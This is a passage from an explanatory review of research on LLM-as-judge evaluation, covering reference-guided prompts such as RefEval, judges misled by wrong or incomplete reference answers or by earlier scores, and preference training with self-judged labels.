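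RefEval, Shi and colleagues' main prompt, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It tells the judge to check each response's facts against the reference, work out why the reference succeeds, and see how closely each response matches it. Content that goes beyond the reference counts against a response. RefMatch tells the judge only to pick the response more similar to the reference, and warns that shared words or formatting don't count as a match if a response doesn't follow the instruction.

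| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | no reference | 72.3% |
| Self-Ref | the judge | 73.3% |
| LLMBar-Ref | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| HREF-Base | no reference | 72.5% |
| HREF-Ref | GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Ref-Free | no reference | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

Self-Ref uses Zheng and colleagues' method, in which the judge answers the question and then receives its own answer as the reference. It gained only 1 percentage point here, compared with 1.7 points when the same prompt used GPT-4o's answer.

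RefEval beat LLMBar-Ref by 5.1 points when both used references from the same model. Some of that difference could come from RefEval's other instructions, such as the one to prefer brief responses. But Ref-Free contains nearly the same instructions without the reference, and it beat LLMBar-Base by only 1.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from telling the judge how to use the reference.

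RefEval beat Ref-Free by 7 points on a set of adversarial pairs, in which the worse response has superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or neat formatting, but departs from the instruction. A reference gives the judge something to check such a response against. On the MT-Bench pairs, RefEval beat Ref-Free by 6 points, but HREF-Base, which uses no reference, came within 0.2 points of RefEval. If RefEval had been compared only with Ref-Free, a weak baseline, the reference would have seemed responsible for an improvement that a different set of instructions can also produce.

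Weaker judges gained the most. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% with Ref-Free to 69.6% with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%, although the paper's appendix describes an improvement for every model. The quality of the reference mattered less than one might expect. References from Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4o, raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 71.0% to 73.1%, close to the 73.5% it reached with GPT-4o's. They did almost nothing for Llama-3.1-70B, which went from 83.2% to 83.4%. (These last figures leave out one of the five datasets.)

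The judges also agreed with one another on 81.4% of verdicts, up from 76.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that references give judges a shared basis for their verdicts. Following the same bad anchor could also make judges agree more often, but here accuracy rose by about as much as agreement.

A pointwise version of RefEval gave similar results. The judges scored each response from 1 to 5, and the response with the higher score counted as the preferred one. For the eleven open judges, the reference raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

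### Training on the labels

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to produce training labels. They started from two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3 to answer 60,000 instructions. They first trained each model to imitate these answers. The model then wrote five new responses to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. The best and worst of the five became a preference pair for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

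The trained models competed against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Source of the preference labels | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| The model as judge, Ref-Free | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model as judge, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
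| ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Labels made with a reference produced better models than labels made without one in all four comparisons, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. They also matched or beat ArmoRM, which needed its own preference data. The result held with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, but the gains were uneven, with Llama gaining 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

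Both benchmarks use OpenAI models as judges, so the scores show that LLM judges prefer the trained models' answers more often. Some of the gain could come from preferences those judges share with DeepSeek-V3. The results across tasks count somewhat against that explanation, because both models improved substantially on coding and maths, where a reference can expose an error, while Qwen gained less on creative tasks.

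### When closeness to the reference stands in for quality

For the ROUGE row, a program measures closeness crudely, by counting shared words and pairs of words. Those labels were better than none but much worse than a judge's on AlpacaEval. A response can be as good as another good answer while sharing few of its words, and for many tasks it can also make different points.

Whether a reference helps seems to depend on how much good responses can differ. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the errors in 310 summaries of news articles. Human annotators had already marked which sentences were wrong. The paper measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

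The judge scored 0.565 with only the summary and 0.769 when it also had the original article. Replacing the article with a correct, human-written reference summary gave 0.552. With both the article and the reference, the judge scored 0.618, so adding a correct answer to a prompt that already contained all the evidence made it much worse.

Adding the reference made the judge worse almost entirely by increasing false alarms. The judge flagged 31% of the sound sentences when given only the article, and 70% when given both the article and the reference. Kumar and colleagues argue that two good summaries leave out different things, so a sentence that is true to the article but missing from the reference looks unsupported. They also suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not test this. Two further runs gave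 nearly the same scores, though all the runs used the same judge and the same set of summaries.

On questions with a single correct answer, the same judge benefited from a reference. It scored 0.645 with only the question and the response, 0.852 with the background text, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of this gain is mechanical, as in Guerra and colleagues' check, because a correct response largely repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers, 88% compared with 85%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many.

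A judge can reject a correct answer because its form differs from the reference. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on short factual answers with labels the authors had checked. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had rejected a correct answer. It rejected "1776" because the reference gave the full date, "Fraternals" because the reference was "fraternal twins", and "114,000" because the exact figure was 114,194. Some of these errors are debatable.

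Such errors don't necessarily cancel when researchers compare two conditions. The paper measured how much models improve when given the first token of an answer as a cue, and nine of the 13 rejected answers came from the cued condition. The improvement was 20.1 points based on the judge's labels and 23.1 based on the checked labels, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

Incomplete references cause the same kind of mistake. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on references made 71 errors in 624 answers, and in 66 of those they were too strict. Most of these 66 errors occurred where the reference list was missing an acceptable answer. In a set of 26 answers that the references marked as wrong but human annotators found factually correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave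 0.65 to 0.78. For factual questions, a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may only show that the reference is incomplete.

For open-ended instructions, how much a reference answer helps also depends on how good the judge is without one. For weak judges, similarity to GPT-4o's answer predicted human preferences better than their own quality judgments did. The eleven open judges were 77.7% accurate with RefMatch, which has them judge similarity to the reference instead of quality, and 73.7% accurate with Ref-Free.

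When GPT-4o was the judge and its own answers were the references, the result reversed. RefMatch reached 84.6%, below GPT-4o's 86.8% with no reference, while RefEval reached 87.6%. A strong judge apparently does worse when it has to treat one good answer as the target, but it can still use that answer to check facts.

Better references helped even strong judges. Shi and colleagues took 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, and one of them rewrote the references without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval on the whole adversarial set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. Some gain was to be expected, because GPT-4o's accuracy on those 23 pairs could hardly fall. But the rewritten references also raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B by 1.6 to 4 points, and the pairs had not been chosen based on those models' errors.

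## Experiments with wrong reference answers

Suppose the reference answer for the shirt problem is wrongly given as "48 euros" and the response is "50 euros", which is correct. The judge should accept the response if its task is to decide whether the response is true, but reject it if its task is to check whether the response agrees with the reference. Experiments have found judges following a wrong reference when they should be judging truth, and ignoring the reference when they should be checking agreement. Sometimes the same model makes both mistakes.

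*No Free Labels* checked the 40 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its maths and reasoning questions, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gives an area of 0 for the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), but the correct area is 3.

### Judging truth with a wrong reference

The researchers corrected those 15 references by hand and added 160 new questions on business and finance, with answers by human experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting any response with a mistake as incorrect. After dropping the responses without a clear majority verdict, the researchers had 1,036 responses for pointwise judging and 604 pairs for pairwise judging, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

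Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judged without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written one. The figures are kappas for agreement with the analysts:

| Judge | Pointwise: none | Own answer | Human | Pairwise: none | Own answer | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
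| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Human references helped every judge in both pointwise and pairwise judging. The paper also concludes that a weak judge with good references beats a strong judge that uses its own answers as references. That holds for pointwise judging, where Qwen reached 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers. In pairwise judging, however, GPT-4o reached 0.64 and Qwen 0.56.

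The averages for the judges' own answers combine correct and wrong answers, which had different effects. On pairs from questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78. On pairs from questions it had got wrong, its own answer lowered kappa from 0.28 to 0.14, while a human reference raised it to 0.80. The other four judges also did worse with their own wrong answers than with no reference, although the margins of error are wide.

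In pointwise judging, four of the five judges did slightly better with their own wrong answers as references than with no reference. A likely reason is that many responses to these harder questions were also wrong, so a judge that rejects a response for not matching a wrong reference will often be right by luck. In the pairwise test, one response is always correct, so being strict with every response doesn't help.

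To test wrong references directly, the researchers edited the human references so that they kept their style but reached a wrong answer. For comparison, they also used references that belonged to other questions. The next table covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. (The paper doesn't say which judging format these kappas come from.)

| Reference | All judgments | Where the judge had also answered correctly |
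|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| From another question | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Edited references made the judges' grading much worse than unrelated ones did. With an edited reference, judges seldom accepted an incorrect response but rejected a large share of the correct ones. Being able to solve the problem helped little, since kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.22 even where the judge had found the right answer itself. The difference between human references and checked GPT-4o answers was within the margin of error, which suggests that it matters whether someone has verified the reference, not who wrote it.

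However, the prompt told the judges that the reference "is always correct", so a judge that rejected a true response was following instructions, and the prompt was partly to blame. The researchers saw GPT-4o disregard a wrong reference several times, but never saw another judge do so. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted the correct response.

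*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei et al., 2023) describes a simpler case from its benchmark of 683 questions in Chinese. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, using a prompt that presented the reference as high-quality. One question asked which country bordering China has the highest GDP. The reference was "Japan", which is wrong, and the response was "India". GPT-4 marked the response as a clear factual error because it contradicted the reference. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the question directly, it answered "India".

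This one case shows that a judge can have the relevant knowledge and not use it, but not how often this happens. Liu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training models to be agreeable assistants makes them worse at correcting a user's mistakes.

### When the judge supplies its own wrong answer

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of judges' own answers as references, using only pointwise judging. Eleven judges assessed answers by three other models on 21 tasks. The researchers generated the references with Zheng and colleagues' method, in which the judge first answers the question itself.

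Without a reference, the judges marked too many responses correct. Averaged over three of the benchmarks, the share they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share. Their own answers, used as references, reduced this error when those answers were right. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the judges' scores for handling wrong responses rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97, where 1 is perfect. When a judge's own answer was wrong, it judged less well because it penalised correct responses that differed from that answer.

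On MMLU Pro the gains outweighed the losses once a judge could answer more than about half of the questions itself. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other datasets. The prompt also told the judge to solve the problem again before comparing the answers. This might have exposed a wrong reference, but a second attempt by the same model will often repeat the mistake.

The method also changes which questions the judge makes mistakes on. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between judging a response correctly and answering the same question correctly, controlling for whether the response was right. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57 when the judge used its own answer. They see this as an advantage because a developer can then choose a judge by how well it answers questions. But the judge's mistakes then cluster on the questions it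 can't answer, which tend to be the ones a benchmark needs to separate the best models.

A judge's own references are also a poor check on its responses. In *No Free Labels*, judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses, and the difference was especially large when they used their own references or none. If a model makes the same mistake in the response and the reference, the two will match.

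### When the reference leaves something out

A reference with no false statements can still mislead a judge if it leaves out an acceptable answer. Such omissions were the usual reason for the overly strict verdicts in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. After finding those errors, the researchers ran a second test on 998 new answers to factual questions.

Annotators labelled 400 of these answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. The paper reports two kinds of error for pointwise judges that score each answer between 0 and 1. The strict error is the average amount by which correct answers score below 1, and the lenient error is the average score of incorrect answers. A judge that gave only a correct-or-incorrect verdict had a strict error of 0.198 and a lenient error of 0.027. Two judges with finer scales had strict errors of 0.161 and 0.169, and lenient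 errors of 0.071 and 0.062 respectively.

The paper's own method retrieves facts from Wikipedia and consults them when an answer doesn't match any reference. It cut the strict error to 0.082, with a lenient error of 0.073. The retrieved facts may not account for all of that improvement, because the method also has the judge fill in a structured form, which a program converts into a score.

The dataset's labels were based on its references. By the paper's estimate, about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong. Some references had gone out of date, so a judge gave a correct, current answer a score of 0.

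Gaps in a reference can also make a judge too lenient. In another case from *AlignBench*, the question was when the modern Olympic Games began, and the reference contained only the year, 1896. The response gave the right year but added that more than 30 countries had taken part, when by the paper's count there were 13. GPT-4 gave it 9 out of 10 and praised the extra background. The reference didn't include the number of countries, and GPT-4 didn't check it any other way.

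### Ignoring the reference when the task is agreement

People who use LLM judges to grade short factual answers usually want the judge to compare each answer only with the reference. The reference may be newer than the judge's training data, or the benchmark may deliberately use invented facts. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can grade this way when the reference contradicts what they learned in training.

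They took questions from four datasets: 1,000 each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. SciQ covers school science, and the others mostly general knowledge. For each question they replaced the original reference with a false one, and had GPT-4o write two responses, one giving the original answer and one giving the false answer. Combining the two references with the two responses produces four cases. One question asked who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, which was Gianluigi Buffon:

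| Reference | Response | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |

GPT-5 wrote the false answers for the plausible swaps, and the researchers kept only the ones that none of their judges accepted as correct. For the goalkeeper question, the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper at that tournament. In a random swap, the false answer comes from a different question in the same dataset and only has to be of the same general type, such as a person or a number. The random swap for the goalkeeper question was Joyce John II.

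Thirteen judges then marked the responses one at a time. The prompt called the reference the "gold target" and defined a correct answer as one that contains the target's important information and doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy with the original references and with the swapped ones. Because the same two responses appear with both references, a fall in accuracy can't come from how the responses are written. A judge that always gave both responses the same verdict would score 50%.

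On SciQ, where the effect was largest for most judges, the results were:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, random swap | Drop, random swap | Drop, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 41.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 42.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 49.3 | 16.5 |
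| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |

(The original-reference column is for the random-swap test. The drops are in percentage points.)

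Matching two names is trivial, and nearly every judge did it almost perfectly with the original references. With randomly swapped references, most performed at about chance or below. The effect was smaller on the other datasets but still large. GPT-4o lost 37.3 points on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA.

With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the responses that matched the reference and rejected 86% of those that gave the true answer. This pattern is more systematic than guessing, although guessing would also give an accuracy near 50%. GPT-4o behaved as if a response had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge, which no response could do.

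The small thinking model, Qwen-3-4B, accepted 93% of the responses that matched the reference, but also 76% of those that contradicted it by giving the true answer. Apparently a response only had to agree with the reference or the truth to be accepted. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to ignoring the reference, accepting 77% of the true answers and 47% of the matching ones. Lee and colleagues emphasise the rejection of matching responses, but for several judges, including GPT-5, accepting true answers that contradicted the reference was the larger error.

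If the references are correct but the judge's knowledge is out of date, a judge like GPT-4o will reject up-to-date answers, while one like the small thinking model will give credit to obsolete ones.

### Whether more capable judges have the same problem

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, and that the problem is a fundamental limitation of current LLM judges. Their figures support the first claim for models that answer without a long reasoning stage. The SciQ drop for the Qwen-2.5 judges grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 57.6 at 72 billion. For Llama-3.1, the drop shrank slightly with size, from 48.0 points to 41.1.

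Among the "thinking" models, trained to reason at length before answering, the larger one did much better. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost only 13.8 points, while that of Qwen-3-4B lost 40.0. Without thinking, the 30B model lost 49.3 points, slightly more than the 4B model.

GPT-5, the newest judge in the study, lost 2.3 points on SciQ and no more than 2.8 in any of the eight tests. The limitation therefore doesn't seem fundamental, since one of the thirteen judges barely has it. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, but some combination of size and training to reason seems to largely solve it. The study can't identify the cause more precisely, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Prompting GPT-4o to reason before its verdict made its drop on these random swaps larger.

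### Evidence that prior knowledge is the cause

If judges fail because they fall back on what they learned in training, they should do well when the false reference matches what they learned. Lee and colleagues tested this by first asking each judge the questions. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap in performance between the original and swapped references nearly disappeared. The judges could evidently follow the instructions and the format, so they probably didn't fail simply because they misunderstood the task.

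One complication is that this test uses only questions where the judge's own answer also conflicted with the original reference. If any conflict were enough to cause the failure, the judges should have done worse with the original references than with the swapped ones, but they did about equally well with both. Perhaps many of the judges' answers were weak guesses that they readily gave up, or near-synonyms of the reference. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer is "separationism" and GPT-4o's is "secularism". Mild disagreement with a reference doesn't seem to be enough to make a judge disregard it.

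Two further comparisons suggest that the gap depends on how much the judge has learned about the subject. For questions about people, the researchers swapped in either very famous names or obscure ones, ranked by Wikipedia page views. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A model has learned a great deal about Elizabeth II, including that she was not a goalkeeper, but may have learned almost nothing about Izumi Iimura, one of the obscure names.

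The other comparison used FreshQA's labels for how quickly each fact changes. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for facts that never change. This is fairly good news for benchmarks about recent events, since judges seem to accept surprising references most readily on topics where their own knowledge is most likely to be out of date. The result also fits the large drops on SciQ, where the facts are stable and appear in many texts.

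The judges' explanations support the same account. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had given the right verdict without explaining itself and the wrong one when asked to reason first. In one, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the response were "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the response wrong. It overrode the reference in this way in all 50 cases. Since the researchers chose cases where reasoning had led to an error, the sample can't show how common such reasoning is.

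### Why judges follow some wrong references and reject others

*No Free Labels* and the swapped-reference study both tested GPT-4o. Its judgments usually followed the wrong reference answers in the first study but not in the second. Differences between the experiments explain much of this.

The questions differed in what the judge had to know or work out. Many questions in *No Free Labels* require a multi-step calculation, and even a model that can find the answer may not notice an error in a worked solution. A question about Mowgli needs only recall. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because the question about China's neighbours also needed only recall, and GPT-4 still followed the reference.

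The prompts also differed in wording. *No Free Labels* told its judges that the reference was always correct, and *AlignBench* told its judges that the reference was good. The standard prompt in the swapped-reference study defined correctness by the gold target but didn't warn that the target might contradict the judge's own knowledge. Adding such a warning reduced GPT-4o's drop but didn't eliminate it.

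The most consistent pattern is that believable wrong references mislead judges more than implausible ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 61% of the responses that matched a plausible false reference, compared with 14% for a random one. In *No Free Labels*, edited references meant to look like genuine solutions did great harm, while references from other questions made little difference. "Japan" is also a believable mistake, because it is a large economy close to China. The errors a human checker is most likely to miss are therefore also the most likely to mislead a judge of truth. An absurd reference causes the most trouble for a judge of agreement, though real benchmarks rarely contain one.

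Rejecting an absurd reference can be reasonable. A person who found "Bing Russell" in an answer key would suspect a clerical error and want to report it. The analysts in *No Free Labels* could do that because they were told to record any error in the reference in their notes, then grade as if the reference were right. The judges in the swapped-reference study could only answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a judge that rejected the reference could only show this through its verdict on the response.

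## Experiments that show the judge an earlier score

An earlier score, such as "previous score: 2", shows the judge only what somebody else thought of the response. Unlike a reference answer, which the judge can compare the response with, it adds no facts about the task and doesn't identify what was wrong. The main experiment on such scores, by Kapetanovic and colleagues, is pointwise.

### The same texts with and without an earlier score

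The researchers wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote one response to each, under instructions to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges then scored the 20 responses from 0 to 5 in three conditions:

- The baseline prompt contained only the task, the response and the rubric.
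- The second prompt also said that the response was a revision.
- The third prompt called it a revision and gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

The earlier scores were all below the acceptance threshold of 4.0 because the experiment imitates a pipeline that sends back only the responses it rejects. The responses stayed the same throughout, and each judge scored each one 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

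The next table compares the third prompt with the baseline:

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
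| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges lowered their scores, two of them only slightly, and the average change was about −0.25. The intervals come from resampling the tasks, because thousands of repeated calls on one text reveal little about other texts. Claude's interval is wide because its score changes varied widely between tasks. GPT-4.1's scores changed less on average, and the changes were more consistent across tasks.

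Larger models were not clearly less affected by the earlier score. Among the three Llama models, the smallest model's scores shifted most and the middle one's hardly changed. Temperature also made little difference.

Acceptance rates did not fall in proportion to the scores. Gemma's mean score dropped by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by almost 6 percentage points. The rise for Llama-3.1-8B is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

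The effect was much weaker for code review (−0.05) than for creative writing (−0.28), summarization (−0.32) or factual questions (−0.34). Faults in code may be easier for a judge to check for itself, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference, since factual answers can also be checked and showed the largest drop. Each category had only five texts, so the choice of texts may explain part of the difference.

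### What the experiment leaves open

The third prompt also contains an attempt number, so the effect of the score alone remains unknown. Telling the judge only that the response was a revision generally had a smaller effect than showing it the full block.

A second limit is that each task had only one response. The experiment measures the reactions to these 20 texts very precisely, but it can't show how the same judge would treat a weak and a strong answer to the same question.

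Scores could also drop without any anchoring because 5 is the top of the scale. A response that scores 5 can only go down, so even an addition that changed the judge's scores at random would lower the average. If this were the whole explanation, scores in the middle of the scale should rise about as often as they fall.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the ceiling explanation in two ways. They first related the change in score to the distance between the baseline score and 5 across all 160 combinations of judge and task. The change was 0.21 points less negative for every extra point of distance, as the explanation predicts. Adjusting for the judge and the type of task gave an estimate of 0.30, but with an interval from −0.05 to 0.65. They then looked only at the 60 combinations with an average baseline score from 3.0 up to 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the mean change was −0.23, close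 to the −0.25 for the whole experiment. The ceiling may have enlarged the drop for some judges, but it can't be the main cause.

The lack of high earlier scores is a more serious limitation. A low earlier score could lower the new one by pulling judges toward the number or by making them stricter with anything that had already failed once. Showing an earlier score of 5 would separate the two explanations, because only a pull toward the number would raise the new score.

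### Earlier scores that are high or correct

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had LLM judges review 98 health research papers and score each from 1 to 4, using the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. The prompt included a score, supposedly from a specialized model that had screened the paper, and instructions to treat it as a "Bayesian prior" and depart from it only on substantial evidence. In one part of the experiment, every paper appeared with each of the four possible scores.

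With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the correlation between the supplied score and the final one was 0.32. Each paper appeared equally often with high and low scores, so the papers' quality can't explain the correlation. It shows moderate assimilation toward the supplied score. The final score matched the supplied one in 32% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from a judge that ignored it.

The same model showed no effect in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. The experiment here used different material, a different scale and a different instruction, which practically asked the judge to anchor. A null result with one prompt therefore doesn't show that a model is immune to anchoring.

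Preiss and Yang also gave the judges the score that human experts had agreed on, rounded to a whole number. This made every judge more accurate. The largest, Llama-3.1-405B, matched the experts on 84% of its reviews, compared with 64% without a score. Accuracy would rise even if the judges assessed the papers no better, because the score they were given was the right answer.

The smaller Llama improved less, from 49% to 55%. It gave 144 correct scores without guidance, and 51 of those became wrong when the prompt supplied the correct score. Some of those changes probably reflect ordinary variation between runs.

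A judge can give one earlier score too much weight even when it is supposed to use earlier scores, for example when it combines several reviewers' opinions of a paper into one recommendation. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimated how much each reviewer's score affected the final decision. The first reviewer's weight was 0.255 for GPT-4o and 0.193 for human committees. If the reviewers are in arbitrary order, there is no reason to give the first one extra weight.

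### Wrong labels in an industrial dataset

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels instead of numbers, using 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's original classifier, Llama-3-8B, had agreed with them on 219 messages and disagreed on 222. The researchers had GPT-4.1 judge both groups again, one message at a time.

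For the 222 errors, the anchor was the wrong label that the classifier had really given:

| GPT-4.1's verdict | No earlier label | Revision note only | Earlier wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Same mistake as the classifier | 65.8% | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Anything else | 12.6% | 11.3% | 7.2% |

The earlier label almost halved the number of corrections, from 48 to 25, while the revision note alone made no real difference. (The prompt with the label also had the extra metadata, as in the main experiment.)

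GPT-4.1 often repeated the classifier's mistake without having seen its label. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges from several companies and found that when one was wrong, another gave the same wrong verdict more often than chance would predict. A second judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, even when it hasn't seen the first verdict.

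For the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without an anchor, it changed 17 to the assigned wrong label (10.2%, interval 5.9% to 15.1%).

These results fill some of the gaps in the main experiment. The three categories have no top end for scores to fall from, and the human labels show that the judgments got worse, which a lower score for a decent summary wouldn't show. In the second group, almost all the added errors matched the wrong label assigned in the prompt. Verdicts matching that label rose from 25 to 41, while all other wrong verdicts went from 27 to 28. If the metadata had only made GPT-4.1 stricter or less careful, the added errors should have spread over both wrong labels.

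However, GPT-4.1 judged old cases rather than live ones, and the researchers don't report that the company's pipeline passes the classifier's labels to a second judge. The wrong labels in the second group were also artificial, since the classifier had labeled those messages correctly. The 10.2% is therefore an estimate of how easily a wrong label sways GPT-4.1. A real pipeline would corrupt correct verdicts at that rate only if all its earlier labels were wrong.

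In a real pipeline, the earlier label would be correct for some messages, and showing it might then help. Without any anchor, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels on 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than the original classifier. When shown the classifier's real labels, it lost 23 correct verdicts in the first group. In the second group, where those labels were correct, seeing them could have fixed up to 52 mistakes. Overall accuracy might have gone up, but nobody tested this. Such a gain would be little use to a company that pays for a second judgment to catch the first one's errors, because the judge would improve mainly on messages the classifier had already labeled correctly.

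### Scores the judge has just given

An earlier score can also come from the same output as the later one. To save money, developers often ask a judge to rate several attributes of a response at once. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so the first rating is part of the context for the second.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, studied this with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 rated each summary from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and consistency is whether they agree with the article, so a well-organized summary can still be full of errors. The correlation between the two was 0.315 in the human ratings and 0.979 in GPT-4's, which makes GPT-4's consistency rating almost redundant.

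But the correlation alone doesn't prove that the first rating influenced the second. A judge that forms one general impression and applies it to every attribute would produce the same pattern, even if it rated each attribute in a separate prompt. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and human raters show it too.

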